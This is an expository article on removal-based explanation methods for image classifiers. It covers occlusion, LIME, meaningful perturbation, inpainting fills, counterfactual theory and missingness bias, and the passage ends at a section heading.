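# Removing an object from an image to explain a classifier: the problem of what to put in its place

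## Explaining a classifier by removing part of the image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and rates how strongly it points to each class on a fixed list. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to freight cars. The number a classifier gives one class is the classifier score, written s(x) for an image x. It is usually a probability. A score of 0.83 for "freight car" means that the network gives that class a probability of 83% and divides the other 17% among the other 999 classes.

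The network computes the score from roughly 150,000 pixel values using millions of learned weights, and nobody can explain the score by reading the weights. People still want an explanation, especially when the score looks wrong. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) begin with a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50, a widely used network, also detects a cow. Their method traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep in the picture, and they suspect that the training photographs included few black sheep.

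The explanation is an attribution map (also called a saliency map), a heatmap that shows how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's score for one class. The same photograph therefore has different maps for "sheep" and "cow".

One family of methods builds these maps by removing a region of the image, running the classifier again, and comparing the new score with the original. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that work this way, for images and for other data. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Removal methods are still in use, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation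 methods for microscope slides, recommends checking their maps against other removal methods and against scores that are themselves based on removing pixels.

For images the whole recipe fits in one line. Let m be the mask, with 1 at every pixel to remove and 0 at every pixel to keep, and let f be the fill, a second image that supplies whatever goes into the gap. The changed image is then

x' = x(1 − m) + f·m

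where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Outside the mask x' equals the original photograph and inside it x' equals the fill. The removal effect is s(x) − s(x'). Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, whose notation this is, give the case of a freight car that a ResNet-50 scored at 0.832. With a grey patch over part of the car the score was 0.391, so the removal effect of that patch is 0.441. The effect can also be negative. When Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, altered a box over the back bumper of a truck, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

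Covert and colleagues describe each removal method by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it analyses, and how it combines the results of many removals into one explanation. The replacement f is part of the first choice. Among the image methods they list, some set the pixels to zero, some use another default colour, some blur them, and one uses a generative model.

### Three ways to choose the mask

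The simplest method slides a patch across the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether a network finds the object or relies on the surrounding scene. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the score of the correct class at every position. On a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the "pomeranian" score dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the score was most sensitive to the wheel. The map shows the removal effect at each position. It requires one run of the classifier per position, which is why Agarwal and Nguyen, who used a patch of 29 × 29 pixels on images of 224 × 224, moved it three pixels at a time. This gives 66 × 66 positions, or 4,356 runs per photograph.

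Covering one patch at a time misses anything that depends on two regions together. If either of two wheels is enough for "car", covering one changes the score little. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which removes many regions at once. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Then it greys out a random set of them, records the score, and repeats this with other random sets, about 1,000 times in the default settings of the public code. For each sample, v_k is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is grey. LIME fits weights w_k so that the sum of w_k·v_k matches the samples' scores with the least squared error, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original photograph. It also limits how many of the w_k can be nonzero, so that a person can take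 in the result. A w_k of 0.2 means that showing superpixel k instead of grey adds about 0.2 to the score, for images not far from the original.

LIME's linear fit is only an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a network may be too non-linear for it to work even on images close to the photograph. They also describe a limit that applies beyond LIME. If a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no set of present and absent regions can express that rule, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole picture.

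Meaningful perturbation, Fong and Vedaldi's method, uses an optimiser to choose which region to remove. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly removed, and the fill is normally a blurred version of the photograph. Gradient descent adjusts the mask over 300 steps until it covers little of the image but still lowers the score. This requires access to the network's gradients, whereas the sliding patch and LIME need only its outputs. In the method's best-known result, the classifier labelled a picture "chocolate sauce", and the learned mask covered a spoon. When Fong and Vedaldi altered the spoon and the sauce-filled jar by hand, the spoon affected the score more. They suggest that ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at.

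An optimiser with this much freedom can also lower the score without removing the object. In early runs it did so by drawing fine swirls along the rim of a cup and, in another picture, by putting sharp-edged shapes in the sky while leaving the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi regard these edits as artefacts of the network, inputs that it would practically never meet in normal operation. To prevent them, they learned a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells and enlarged it, penalised rough masks, and shifted the image by a few pixels at random during the search, so that the search would not favour a mask that works only in one exact position.

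### Deletion, preservation and the deletion metric

The search for a mask can have either of two goals, and Fong and Vedaldi set out both. The deletion objective is the search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

minimise λ·|m| + s(x')

Here |m| is the sum of the mask values, that is, the area removed, and λ is a price per pixel. The preservation objective is the search for the smallest region that keeps the score when everything else is removed:

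minimise λ·|1 − m| − s(x')

(Fong and Vedaldi write their masks with 1 for kept pixels, so the two area terms look swapped in their paper.) Deletion finds evidence the network needs, and preservation finds evidence that is enough by itself. These can differ a lot. In a photograph of two pomeranians, deletion has to cover both dogs, while preservation can keep one and discard the other. For most pictures, though, deletion seems to select the smaller region. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gives sparser explanations, because fewer pixels have to be removed to destroy the evidence for a class than have to be kept to maintain it.

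Both formulas depend on λ, the penalty per pixel, which has no obvious right value. A later method, from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), removes the trade-off between area and score by fixing the area in advance. It finds the mask of that area with the strongest effect on the score, then looks for the smallest area at which the score still reaches a set level.

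The deletion metric tests an existing attribution map, whatever method produced it. Petsiuk and colleagues rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map, remove them in that order, and plot the classifier's score against the fraction removed. The metric is the area under this curve. Lower is better, because a good map ranks first the pixels whose removal hurts the score most. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with an area of 0.27, and interprets this as about 27% of the pixels having to be removed before the network completely stops recognizing the bird. That interpretation is exact only for a curve that stays at 1 and then falls straight to 0, but it gives a rough sense of the scale. A companion test, the insertion metric, adds pixels to an empty or blurred canvas in order of importance, so a larger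 area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted the deletion metric to judge a map without relying on human opinion about where the evidence ought to be. The usual alternative was to compare the map with a box that a person had drawn around the object. But if a network labels a picture "car" partly because of the road, a map that marks the road is correct, and the comparison counts it as an error. Like the methods it tests, the deletion metric needs a fill, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant colour.

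### What goes into the gap

Text does not have this problem. Removing a word from a sentence leaves a shorter sentence, which a text classifier can process like any other. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to text, they recorded each word as present or absent and left out the absent ones. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers when all three methods appeared, cannot process an image with missing pixels. It slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels and multiplies each value under the filter by a learned weight, so it needs a value at every pixel. Setting the removed pixels to zero still gives them a colour. Programmers usually subtract the average colour of the training photographs before an image enters the network, so a zero there stands for a mid grey.

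Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) note in *REVEX*, a study of removal methods for video, that a pixel can't be directly removed from visual data, so something has to replace it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term "missingness bias" for the error that occurs when a classifier reacts to the replacement or the mask's pattern instead of the remaining pixels. Vision transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a set of patches, can leave patches out without replacing them.

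The most elaborate fill comes from an inpainter, a generative model that takes a photograph and a mask and fills the masked pixels with content that fits the rest of the image. Agarwal and Nguyen, who built inpainting versions of all three methods, used DeepFill-v1, which takes about a fifth of a second per image on one graphics card. DeepFill-v1 is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In training, one network fills holes while a second learns to tell filled images from real ones, and the first learns to produce fills that the second classifies as real. Once trained, a GAN inpainter fills the gap in a single pass and often produces the same fill each time for the same photograph and mask. A diffusion inpainter is slower because it starts from random noise in the gap and removes the noise over many small steps, each guided by the visible pixels. The starting noise differs between runs,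 so the same gap may be filled with grass in one run and a fence in another. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes diffusion inpainters as huge pre-trained models that can produce more realistic images.

Papers often call the result a counterfactual image, but they use the term in two ways. In the first, somebody names an object, removes it, and measures how the score changes, for example by removing a dog's owner from the picture and checking whether the "dog" score rises, falls or stays the same. Covert and colleagues use this sense when they describe feature removal as subtractive counterfactual reasoning, which means imagining a situation with one element taken away. In the second, an algorithm edits the image, ideally as little as possible, until the classifier changes its answer, and the edit is the explanation. The algorithm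 might lengthen a pomeranian's legs and narrow its muzzle until the label changes to another breed, without removing anything. Meaningful perturbation falls between the two, because it removes parts of the image but searches for the removal that lowers the score. From here on, "counterfactual image" means a photograph with a named object removed.

Mill's method requires two cases that differ in one circumstance, but a photograph and its edited copy differ in two, because the object has been removed and a fill has been added. The camera recorded no light from whatever stood behind the object, so the fill is invented, however good it looks, and the score s(x') reflects both the fill and the loss of the object. Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car example shows how large the problem can be. A grey patch over part of the car lowered the score by 0.441. When they greyed out scattered pieces of the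 background and left the car in view, the score fell from 0.832 to 0.003. The network may depend almost entirely on a freight car's surroundings, or it may fail on any picture full of grey holes, and the removal effect is 0.829 in either case.

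## What it means for an object to be absent from a photograph

A removal effect compares a photograph with the same photograph "without" an object, and "without" can mean at least five things. Suppose a woman stands on a sunny lawn with a small dog in her arms. A classifier gives the photograph a high score for "dog", and we want to know how much of that score comes from the woman. The mask covers her but not the visible part of the dog.

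### Five meanings of absence

In a photograph of a woman and a dog on a lawn, the woman could be covered by a piece of grey card, cut to her outline and placed between her and the camera. She would still be on the lawn behind the card, and her shadow would still lie on the grass, but the photograph would show a dog and a grey shape. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square produces images of this kind.

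"Absent" can also mean that the region is unknown. The scene stays as it was, but the classifier has to score it without the information in the masked pixels. No single image can represent this. One way to compute the score is to fill the region with each thing it might contain, run the classifier on every version, and average the results, giving more weight to likelier contents. Whether those weights should depend on the rest of the picture is a separate question. If they do, and the masked region is a woman holding a dog that is still visible, many of the likely fills will contain a person, because a dog at chest height is usually in somebody's arms.

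A photograph shows a woman in front of a hedge, with her forearm covering part of a dog. If she were taken away, the light she blocked would reach the camera, revealing the hedge behind her and the hidden part of the dog, and her shadow would disappear from the grass. The true removal image is the photograph that the camera would have recorded from the same place at the same moment if someone had taken her away.

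In a photograph of a woman holding a dog, something else could replace the woman, such as a man, a child or a garden table. Each replacement gives a different image and usually a different score. The result therefore compares two images, such as a dog in a woman's arms and a dog on a table, and means little unless the reader knows what replaced her. If a second dog replaced her, the "dog" score may well go up.

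The image changes most if we suppose that she was never there. If she had stayed at home that day, the dog would probably have stayed with her, and the photographer would have pointed the camera at something else. If a friend had brought the dog, it might be sitting on the grass on a lead. In either case, every pixel could differ from the original, including those outside the mask.

Agarwal and Nguyen describe the ideal experiment as taking the object out of the scene, which reveals what is behind it, while everything else stays the same. They call this impractical in most real applications, so methods cover the object with a fill instead.

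### What has to leave with the object

Even a perfect fill would not give the true removal image of the woman on the lawn. The fill changes only the pixels inside the mask, so her shadow, which lies outside it, would remain.

Shadows are the most familiar effect an object has on its surroundings. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing objects from video, also lists others: reflections, the effect of a glass object on the light passing through it, steam and smoke, the light from a lamp, and physical traces such as footprints, ripples and displaced objects. Finding these effects takes a good deal of inference. According to the checklist in *EffectLearner* (2026), which also deals with video, finding an object's shadow means working out the direction of the light from surrounding objects, inspecting the surfaces where a shadow could fall, and separating the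 object's shadow from overlapping ones.

Widening the mask does not solve the problem, as Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ObjectDrop*. An inpainter draws the masked pixels from P(X_o | X_s = x_s), the probability of the masked part given the visible part. If a tight mask leaves a woman's shadow visible, the masked part most likely contains a woman, so the inpainter tends to put a person back. A mask wide enough to cover every shadow and reflection also hides real parts of the scene. The grass in the shadow was darker but still visible, and the inpainter now has to generate it too. Winter and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model on photographs taken with and without an object, so that it learned to change pixels outside the mask.

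People notice whether an object's visual effects, such as its shadow, are removed along with it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which removes objects from road scenes to test driving models, compared three removal methods. Its five annotators rated ObjectClear highest, at an average of 4.61 out of 5. ObjectClear can edit beyond the mask to remove shadows, reflections and glare. However, Ekin and colleagues found that current video models often leave such effects behind even when the masked region looks right.

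An object can be absent from a photograph because it was taken away or because it was never there. If someone lifted a woman off a lawn, her footprints would stay. Ekin and colleagues aim to show the scene as if the object had never been present. However, they made their 90 real test pairs by filming a scene, taking the object out and filming again, which would leave any footprints in place. For their 90 synthetic pairs, they generated the empty scene first and then added the object, so the empty scene would have no footprints from it. Neither procedure leaves the object's shadow in the empty scene, but the first can leave other traces that outlast the object's presence.

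The woman also holds up the dog. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of dependence as part of removal. It trains a video model on simulated pairs in which other objects fall, or miss a collision, once the chosen object is gone. In its results, a balloon floats up when the person holding it disappears. In a still photograph, where the dog should be depends on when the woman disappeared. If she disappeared as the shutter opened, the dog hangs in the air, because it falls only about a tenth of a millimetre during an exposure of 1/200 of a second. If she disappeared half a second earlier, the dog has had time to fall about 1.2 metres and is on the grass or close to it. The hovering dog is the more literal reading of "the same moment", so a true removal image may look unnatural. This image is also off-distribution, which means it is so unlike the classifier's training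 photographs that its score has no settled meaning.

### One photograph, two removal effects

Suppose a remover handles the shadow correctly and everyone agrees that the dog hovers. There is still the question of what was behind the woman, and a short argument shows that the photograph cannot always settle it:

1. A photograph records only the nearest surface in each direction from the camera.
2. Two scenes that differ only behind the object therefore give the same photograph.
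3. The true removal images of those scenes differ.
4. A classifier may score those two images differently.
5. So no method that sees only the photograph can always return the right removal effect.

In Winter and colleagues' notation, a photograph is x = G(o, S), where G is the physical process that forms an image, o is the object and S is the rest of the scene. The true removal image is G(∅, S), where ∅ means no object. In scene S₁ there is only hedge behind the woman, while in S₂ a second dog sits behind her, completely hidden by her long coat. Both scenes give the same photograph x. Suppose that x has a "dog" score of 0.80, G(∅, S₁) scores 0.70 and G(∅, S₂) scores 0.95. The removal effect of the woman is then 0.10 in S₁, where she raises the score, and −0.15 in S₂, where she lowers it. A deterministic method receives the same input for both scenes and returns the same number, which must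 be wrong by at least 0.125, half the gap between the two effects, in at least one scene. Random fills do not help, because the expected error is still at least 0.125 in at least one scene.

The premise about nearest surfaces is false for transparent objects. Some light from behind a wine glass reaches the camera, and Winter and colleagues keep the object's pixels in their model's input, rather than blanking them out, partly so that the model can use this information. Light can also reach the camera indirectly. A window beside the woman might reflect the second dog, or the dog's shadow might extend past the woman's. The premise should be about differences that don't detectably change the light reaching the camera by any route, and many such differences are possible behind an opaque object.

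Video can reveal the background. If the woman walks across the lawn, earlier and later frames show the hedge behind her. Motamed and colleagues describe an older line of video methods as uncovering existing background pixels instead of making new ones. The conclusion covers only methods that see a single photograph, so it does not apply to these. But video does not always help, because a fixed camera will never show the wall behind a wardrobe that stays in place. Several viewpoints would help if the wardrobe stands away from the wall, but an ImageNet photograph usually comes without a second view.

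The argument also holds when the background is repetitive. If the woman stands in front of a brick wall, more bricks are a very good guess, but a drainpipe narrower than she is could be hidden behind her without changing the photograph. The pair of scenes that the argument needs therefore still exists, though one scene is less likely than the other. The two scenes must also give different images once she is removed, which rules out scenes that differ only behind the hedge, but one suitable pair is enough.

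If the classifier gave the same "dog" score whatever stood behind the woman, the missing background wouldn't matter, at least for that score. One can check this for a given photograph by trying several backgrounds. In general, though, it would be strange if a "dog" score never changed when a second dog appeared behind her.

### How people and models complete hidden surfaces

People constantly guess at hidden surfaces without noticing. Psychologists call this amodal completion, which means perceiving a whole object when part of it is hidden. *Image Amodal Completion* (2022), a survey of computer methods for the same task, gives the example of a dog that people see as a complete animal even though grass hides its body. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) describes the process as an inference in which the visual system uses current evidence and prior knowledge to make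 its best guess about the hidden part.

When people guess what is behind an obstacle, they extend an edge if it can connect smoothly with an edge on the other side, and they tend to complete shapes symmetrically. On the lawn, the top of the hedge runs up to the woman on one side and continues at the same height on the other, so it very probably runs behind her. These cues give almost no information about whether a dog is sitting behind her coat.

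When people visually complete a partly covered object, symmetry and shape can override what they know about it. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) cites work by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa in which people's completions followed these cues even when the result conflicted with how such objects look, or with the memory of having seen the object uncovered. So people do not always see the completion they would judge most likely if asked.

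*A Computational Model for Amodal Completion* (2015) describes a model that takes one flat image and generates several arrangements of objects in depth, all of which would produce that image. The model completes hidden contours by minimising Euler's elastica, a quantity that grows with a curve's length and with how sharply it bends. It then uses Bayesian inference to select the most plausible arrangement, based on the shapes of the objects and the effort of bringing them into position.

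A classifier may not fill in the hidden parts of a scene as people do. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, includes pictures of squares with a notch cut out of them. When a white disk sits in the notch, people quickly and automatically see a full square behind a disk. *MindSet* cites a test in which VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, showed no evidence of doing this with the same pictures. VGG-16 is an old design, and simple squares are very different from photographs, so the result may not carry over. If it does, then when grey card covers a woman on a lawn, a person assumes that the lawn continues behind the card, while the network treats the lawn as ending at the card's edge.

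### Pearl's first step and Lewis's closest worlds

A question about what a photograph would have shown is a counterfactual, and there are worked-out theories of those. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a model with background variables U, further variables V, and a function for each variable in V that sets its value from the others. To find what Y would have been had X been x, given evidence e, he takes three steps:

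1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the background conditions from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Prediction: use the changed model to compute the probability of Y.

For the lawn, e is the photograph, u is the scene with everything hidden in it, X is whether the woman is there, and Y is the classifier's score. The action is to delete the woman. Prediction is under control too, at least in principle: Winter and colleagues call the physics of image formation relatively well understood, and the classifier can score any image one gives it. Abduction is where the photograph falls short. It rules out every scene that would have looked different, but S₁ and S₂ would have looked the same, and so by Bayes' rule

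P(S₁ | x) / P(S₂ | x) = P(S₁) / P(S₂)

The photograph does not change the relative probability of the two scenes. Any preference for the plain hedge comes from prior knowledge about parks, coats and dogs. Winter and colleagues cite similar results for learning systems, which generally cannot recover such hidden variables from images alone without strong prior assumptions. If S₁ and S₂ are the only candidates and the second dog has a probability of 2%, Pearl's procedure gives a removal effect of 0.10 with probability 98% and −0.15 with probability 2%, so getting a single number requires averaging.

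Pearl also distinguishes two kinds of question that are easy to confuse when filling a gap. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" holds Kennedy's death fixed and looks for another explanation. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" changes what Oswald did and leaves the death open. Asking an inpainter what other than this woman would fit the rest of the photograph is a question of the first kind. The rest includes a dog at chest height and a human shadow on the grass, so the answer is probably another person. Asking what the scene would be like without her is a question of the second kind, and the shadow and the dog's support would change too.

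The philosopher David Lewis had an older account based on possible worlds. His 1973 book, quoted by Arregui (2025) in *Counterfactuals*, begins with the example that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Lewis took this to mean that they topple over in any possible world where they have no tails and which resembles the actual world as closely as their having no tails permits. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) ranks the kinds of resemblance. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

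On these priorities, there is a right answer about the background, even though the photograph doesn't show it. The background was already there, and removing the woman at the last moment doesn't require it to change, so it is the same in the closest worlds. The dog in her arms is harder to place. For the woman to vanish on the spot would probably take a large violation of the laws of nature, whereas a few extra neurons firing a little earlier could make her walk off. Lewis allows for a short transition period of this sort and adds that it might go in a variety of ways, so there may be no true statement about it in any detail. She might have put the dog down first, or handed it to the photographer. Someone could know every fact about the park that afternoon and still be unable to say where the dog would be.

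An example from Lewis shows how "taken away" turns into "never there". Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. So if he asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument. He accepts it in special contexts, but on the standard reading the past stays as it was and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. The same reasoning can apply to the photograph. If the woman were not on the lawn, she would have to have stayed at home, and then the dog would not be there either.

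The underlying difficulty is deciding which facts to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces it to Nelson Goodman, who observed in 1947 that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes oxygen, a dry match and an apparently endless list of further conditions, and that it is hard to specify the list without relying on other counterfactuals. Most theorists now think that context largely determines which facts to hold fixed. Pearl prefers his own account because it rests on mechanisms and needs no measure of similarity between worlds, but whoever builds the model still has to make this choice. For example, changing the variable "she is in the frame" produces a different image from changing "she came to the park".

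### The reply that only pixels matter

Someone who works on classifiers might say that it doesn't matter what was behind the woman. Agarwal and Nguyen define a classifier as a function on pixels, so it has a value for every possible image, including one with a dog and a grey hole in the shape of a woman. On this view, an explanation describes the classifier s, and s(x) − s(x') is exact for any fill.

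The reply is right for an object that is covered. If the question is how the score changes when these pixels turn grey, the grey image is the correct one, whatever is true of the hedge. The reply also works for a replaced object if someone supplies the replacement's pixels, and for an unknown region if someone chooses a probability distribution over the fills, though that choice must be justified separately. It does not work for an object that was taken away or never there, because those descriptions are about the scene, and two different scenes can produce the same photograph.

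Accepting the reply also limits what one may conclude. It is a fact about s that turning these pixels grey lowers the "dog" score by 0.2, but "the classifier relies on the owner" is usually meant as a prediction that dogs in other photographs will score lower when no owner is in view. Hardly any of those photographs have a grey, person-shaped area; they show lawns, hedges and sofas where an owner might have been, so the effect of greying out the pixels may not predict their scores.

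## Grey patches, blur and leaving the region out

The simplest fills are a flat colour (usually black, or the average grey of the training photographs), random noise, and a blurred copy of the region itself. None of them tries to guess what was behind the object. They leave traces of the object, such as its outline or colours, which keep the score up and make the removal effect too small. They also produce an off-distribution image, on which the score often drops sharply for reasons that have little to do with the object, and this makes the removal effect too large. Because the removal effect is a single number, it doesn't show how much each error contributed.

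### Traces of the object

The formula x' = x(1 − m) + f·m leaves a masked pixel unchanged wherever the fill f equals the original image x. A black patch over the black back of a killer whale therefore changes almost nothing, and the measured effect of removing the back is close to zero even if the classifier depends heavily on it.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe the same blind spot in integrated gradients, an attribution method that uses a whole baseline image b to stand for absence. The method moves in a straight line from b to the photograph x and adds up the gradients of the score on the way. The attribution of pixel i is

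(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

The factor in front is zero for every pixel that has the baseline's colour, so with a black baseline the map never marks a black pixel. Any other flat colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. A "neutral" value can also carry a meaning, as in a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues. If zero stands for a missing blood sugar reading, a patient whose blood sugar really is zero gets an attribution of zero for it, although that level would be fatal.

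Blur has no fixed colour, but it keeps the object's broad shape and colouring. Agarwal and Nguyen took 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and blurred the whole of each one, using the same blur radius as meaningful perturbation. The target class still scored 0.32 on average, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. A search for the smallest region that lowers the score to near zero when blurred can therefore fail on some of these photographs, because even blurring the whole picture doesn't lower the score that far.

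A small effect from blurring is also ambiguous. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a network robust to blur or added noise may respond little to the change even if it relies heavily on the region, because enough of the evidence remains. Flat colours destroy more of the evidence but lack blur's advantage of not adding sharp edges. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that they tend to add both edges and fine detail that the photograph did not have.

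### Jigsaw puzzles, mazes and paper towels

The freight car's score fell almost to zero when only pieces of its background were grey. When Agarwal and Nguyen filled the same holes with generated content, the score fell less. This suggests that the grey itself lowered the score, but the loss of the background could also explain the drop. Given a freight car, an inpainter will probably generate something like a railway, which restores surroundings the network might depend on.

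The labels that a network gives to such images are better evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 samples each and recorded the top class for all 100,000 images with grey holes. About 20.5% of them fell into just three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze, and hen-of-the-wood, which is a frilly mushroom. Photographs of dogs and photographs of nails ended up with the same labels. A dog's surroundings don't usually point to a jigsaw puzzle, so the pattern of holes is the likely cause. With generated fills in the same holes, the labels spread almost evenly over the classes. (The 200 photographs were not a random sample. In half of them inpainting had made LIME's maps more stable, and in the other half less, so the share could be different for ordinary photographs.)

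LIME fits its weights to the scores of these samples, so if the score is near zero whatever the sample hides, there is little variation to fit. In one example with a kuvasz, a large white dog, the network labelled four of five grey samples "paper towel". The resulting maps depend heavily on which random samples LIME draws. With 150 superpixels and 500 samples, the average rank correlation between maps of the same photograph was 0.155, where 1 would mean the same order of importance every time. With 50 superpixels, it was 0.573.

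Even one grey patch can cause a milder version of the problem. On a photograph of a nail, the "nail" score began to fall while a sliding 53 × 53 pixel patch was still far from the nail. Across 1,000 photographs, a grey patch outside the box around the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a generated fill in a patch of the same size. Some of the 0.09 may be real dependence on the background, but a map made this way shows a broad halo of importance around the object, which a reader could easily take for context that the network uses.

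### Four ways to fill a bird

Agarwal and Nguyen also compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They used a segmentation network to find each bird's outline, filled the outline in each of the four ways, and counted how often Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, still gave the right class. They also used LPIPS, which compares images by the internal responses of a neural network, to measure how different each filled image looked from the original.

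| Fill | Still classified correctly | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 0 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 3.186 |
| Inpainted | 8.9% | 3.208 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 3.639 |

They conclude that the inpainter removes the bird's distinguishing features more effectively than blur or grey. The comparison with blur is hard to dispute. But noise beat inpainting on both measures, and would be the best of the four fills if a lower share of correct answers meant a better removal. Since the bird's outline is still visible in the noise-filled images but not in the inpainted ones, it is more likely that the noise disrupts the classifier's response to the rest of the picture. Grey may do some of this too, so its 13.3% could have been raised by the visible outline and lowered by the disruption.

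It is also unclear what share of birds Inception-v3 should still name correctly after a perfect removal. The share could be higher than the 0.1% expected from random guessing, because habitat is a clue to species. Open water and reeds, for example, make a duck more likely than an ostrich. The right figure is the share Inception-v3 would name correctly from photographs of the same places without the birds, but nobody took those photographs. A fill that scores below this figure has removed too much or added something misleading, so a low score alone does not show that the removal was good.

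### Measuring missingness bias

Jain and colleagues studied how classifiers respond to the holes left by removing parts of an image. They compared ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million. They used the same basic data augmentation for both, random crops and flips, and tested them on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed patches at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. For ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for ViT-S they left them out of the input.

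When they removed half the patches at random, ResNet-50's answers piled up in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The answers of ViT-S stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes, as they should be for a test set with about the same number of photographs in each. To measure the skew, they used the entropy of the predicted classes,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of photographs that the network assigns to class k. With 1,000 equally common classes H is about 10 bits, and if all the answers fell evenly into four classes it would be 2 bits. ResNet-50's entropy dropped steeply as the black patches multiplied, while that of ViT-S stayed high.

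ResNet-50 also switched to another class quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so lost evidence probably doesn't explain the switch. Jain and colleagues took the photographs whose label changed and measured how close the new label was to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns in which two breeds of dog are neighbours. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly irrelevant to the picture, while ViT-S's were related. In their flatworm example, ResNet-50 predicted crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling depending on which patches were black, and ViT-S predicted flatworm or sea slug.

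Similarly, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that black patches in random places lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than black patches over the most salient parts of the image. This is hard to explain by lost evidence, since hiding the most salient parts should then have lowered accuracy faster. They explain that scattered black squares look much like a maze or crossword, whereas the salient patches lie next to each other and form one blob.

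Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, one for each way of setting red, green and blue to either zero or full. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the k most important patches from each map and divided the number in common by the number that appeared in either. For ResNet-50, maps of the same photograph made with different colours agreed hardly more than random maps would. The ViT-S maps necessarily agreed perfectly, because removed patches were left out of the input rather than filled with a colour.

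They then tested whether LIME's maps identify the patches that matter. For each network they compared its own LIME map with the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of the other architecture, and a random map. They removed the top k patches according to each map and counted how many predictions stayed the same. On ResNet-50, all four maps changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed them fastest, followed by the map of the identical network with a different start, while the ResNet-50 and random maps had little effect. Masks learned by Fong and Vedaldi's method were also indistinguishable from random masks in this test on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 maps may still have had some value, because black patches changed the predictions so readily that even a good map might have looked no better than a random one.

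The appendices report the main experiments with other settings. Replacing black with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel barely changed the results. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, and people could still roughly recognise the class of a fully blurred photograph. Very large patches also reduced the bias. It appeared with superpixels and in older convolutional networks too. None of the tests used a generated fill, so the results apply to flat colours, noise and blur but not directly to inpainting.

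One appendix experiment comes close to removing a named object. Jain and colleagues took 21,634 photographs with people in them from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and removed the people except where another object's box contained the region. They then compared the other objects each network detected before and after the removal. The vision transformer's lists changed less. That may be a sign of less bias, but a more stable list isn't necessarily more accurate, because if a network uses people as evidence for skateboards, its confidence in the skateboard should fall when the person is removed.

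### The search for a neutral baseline

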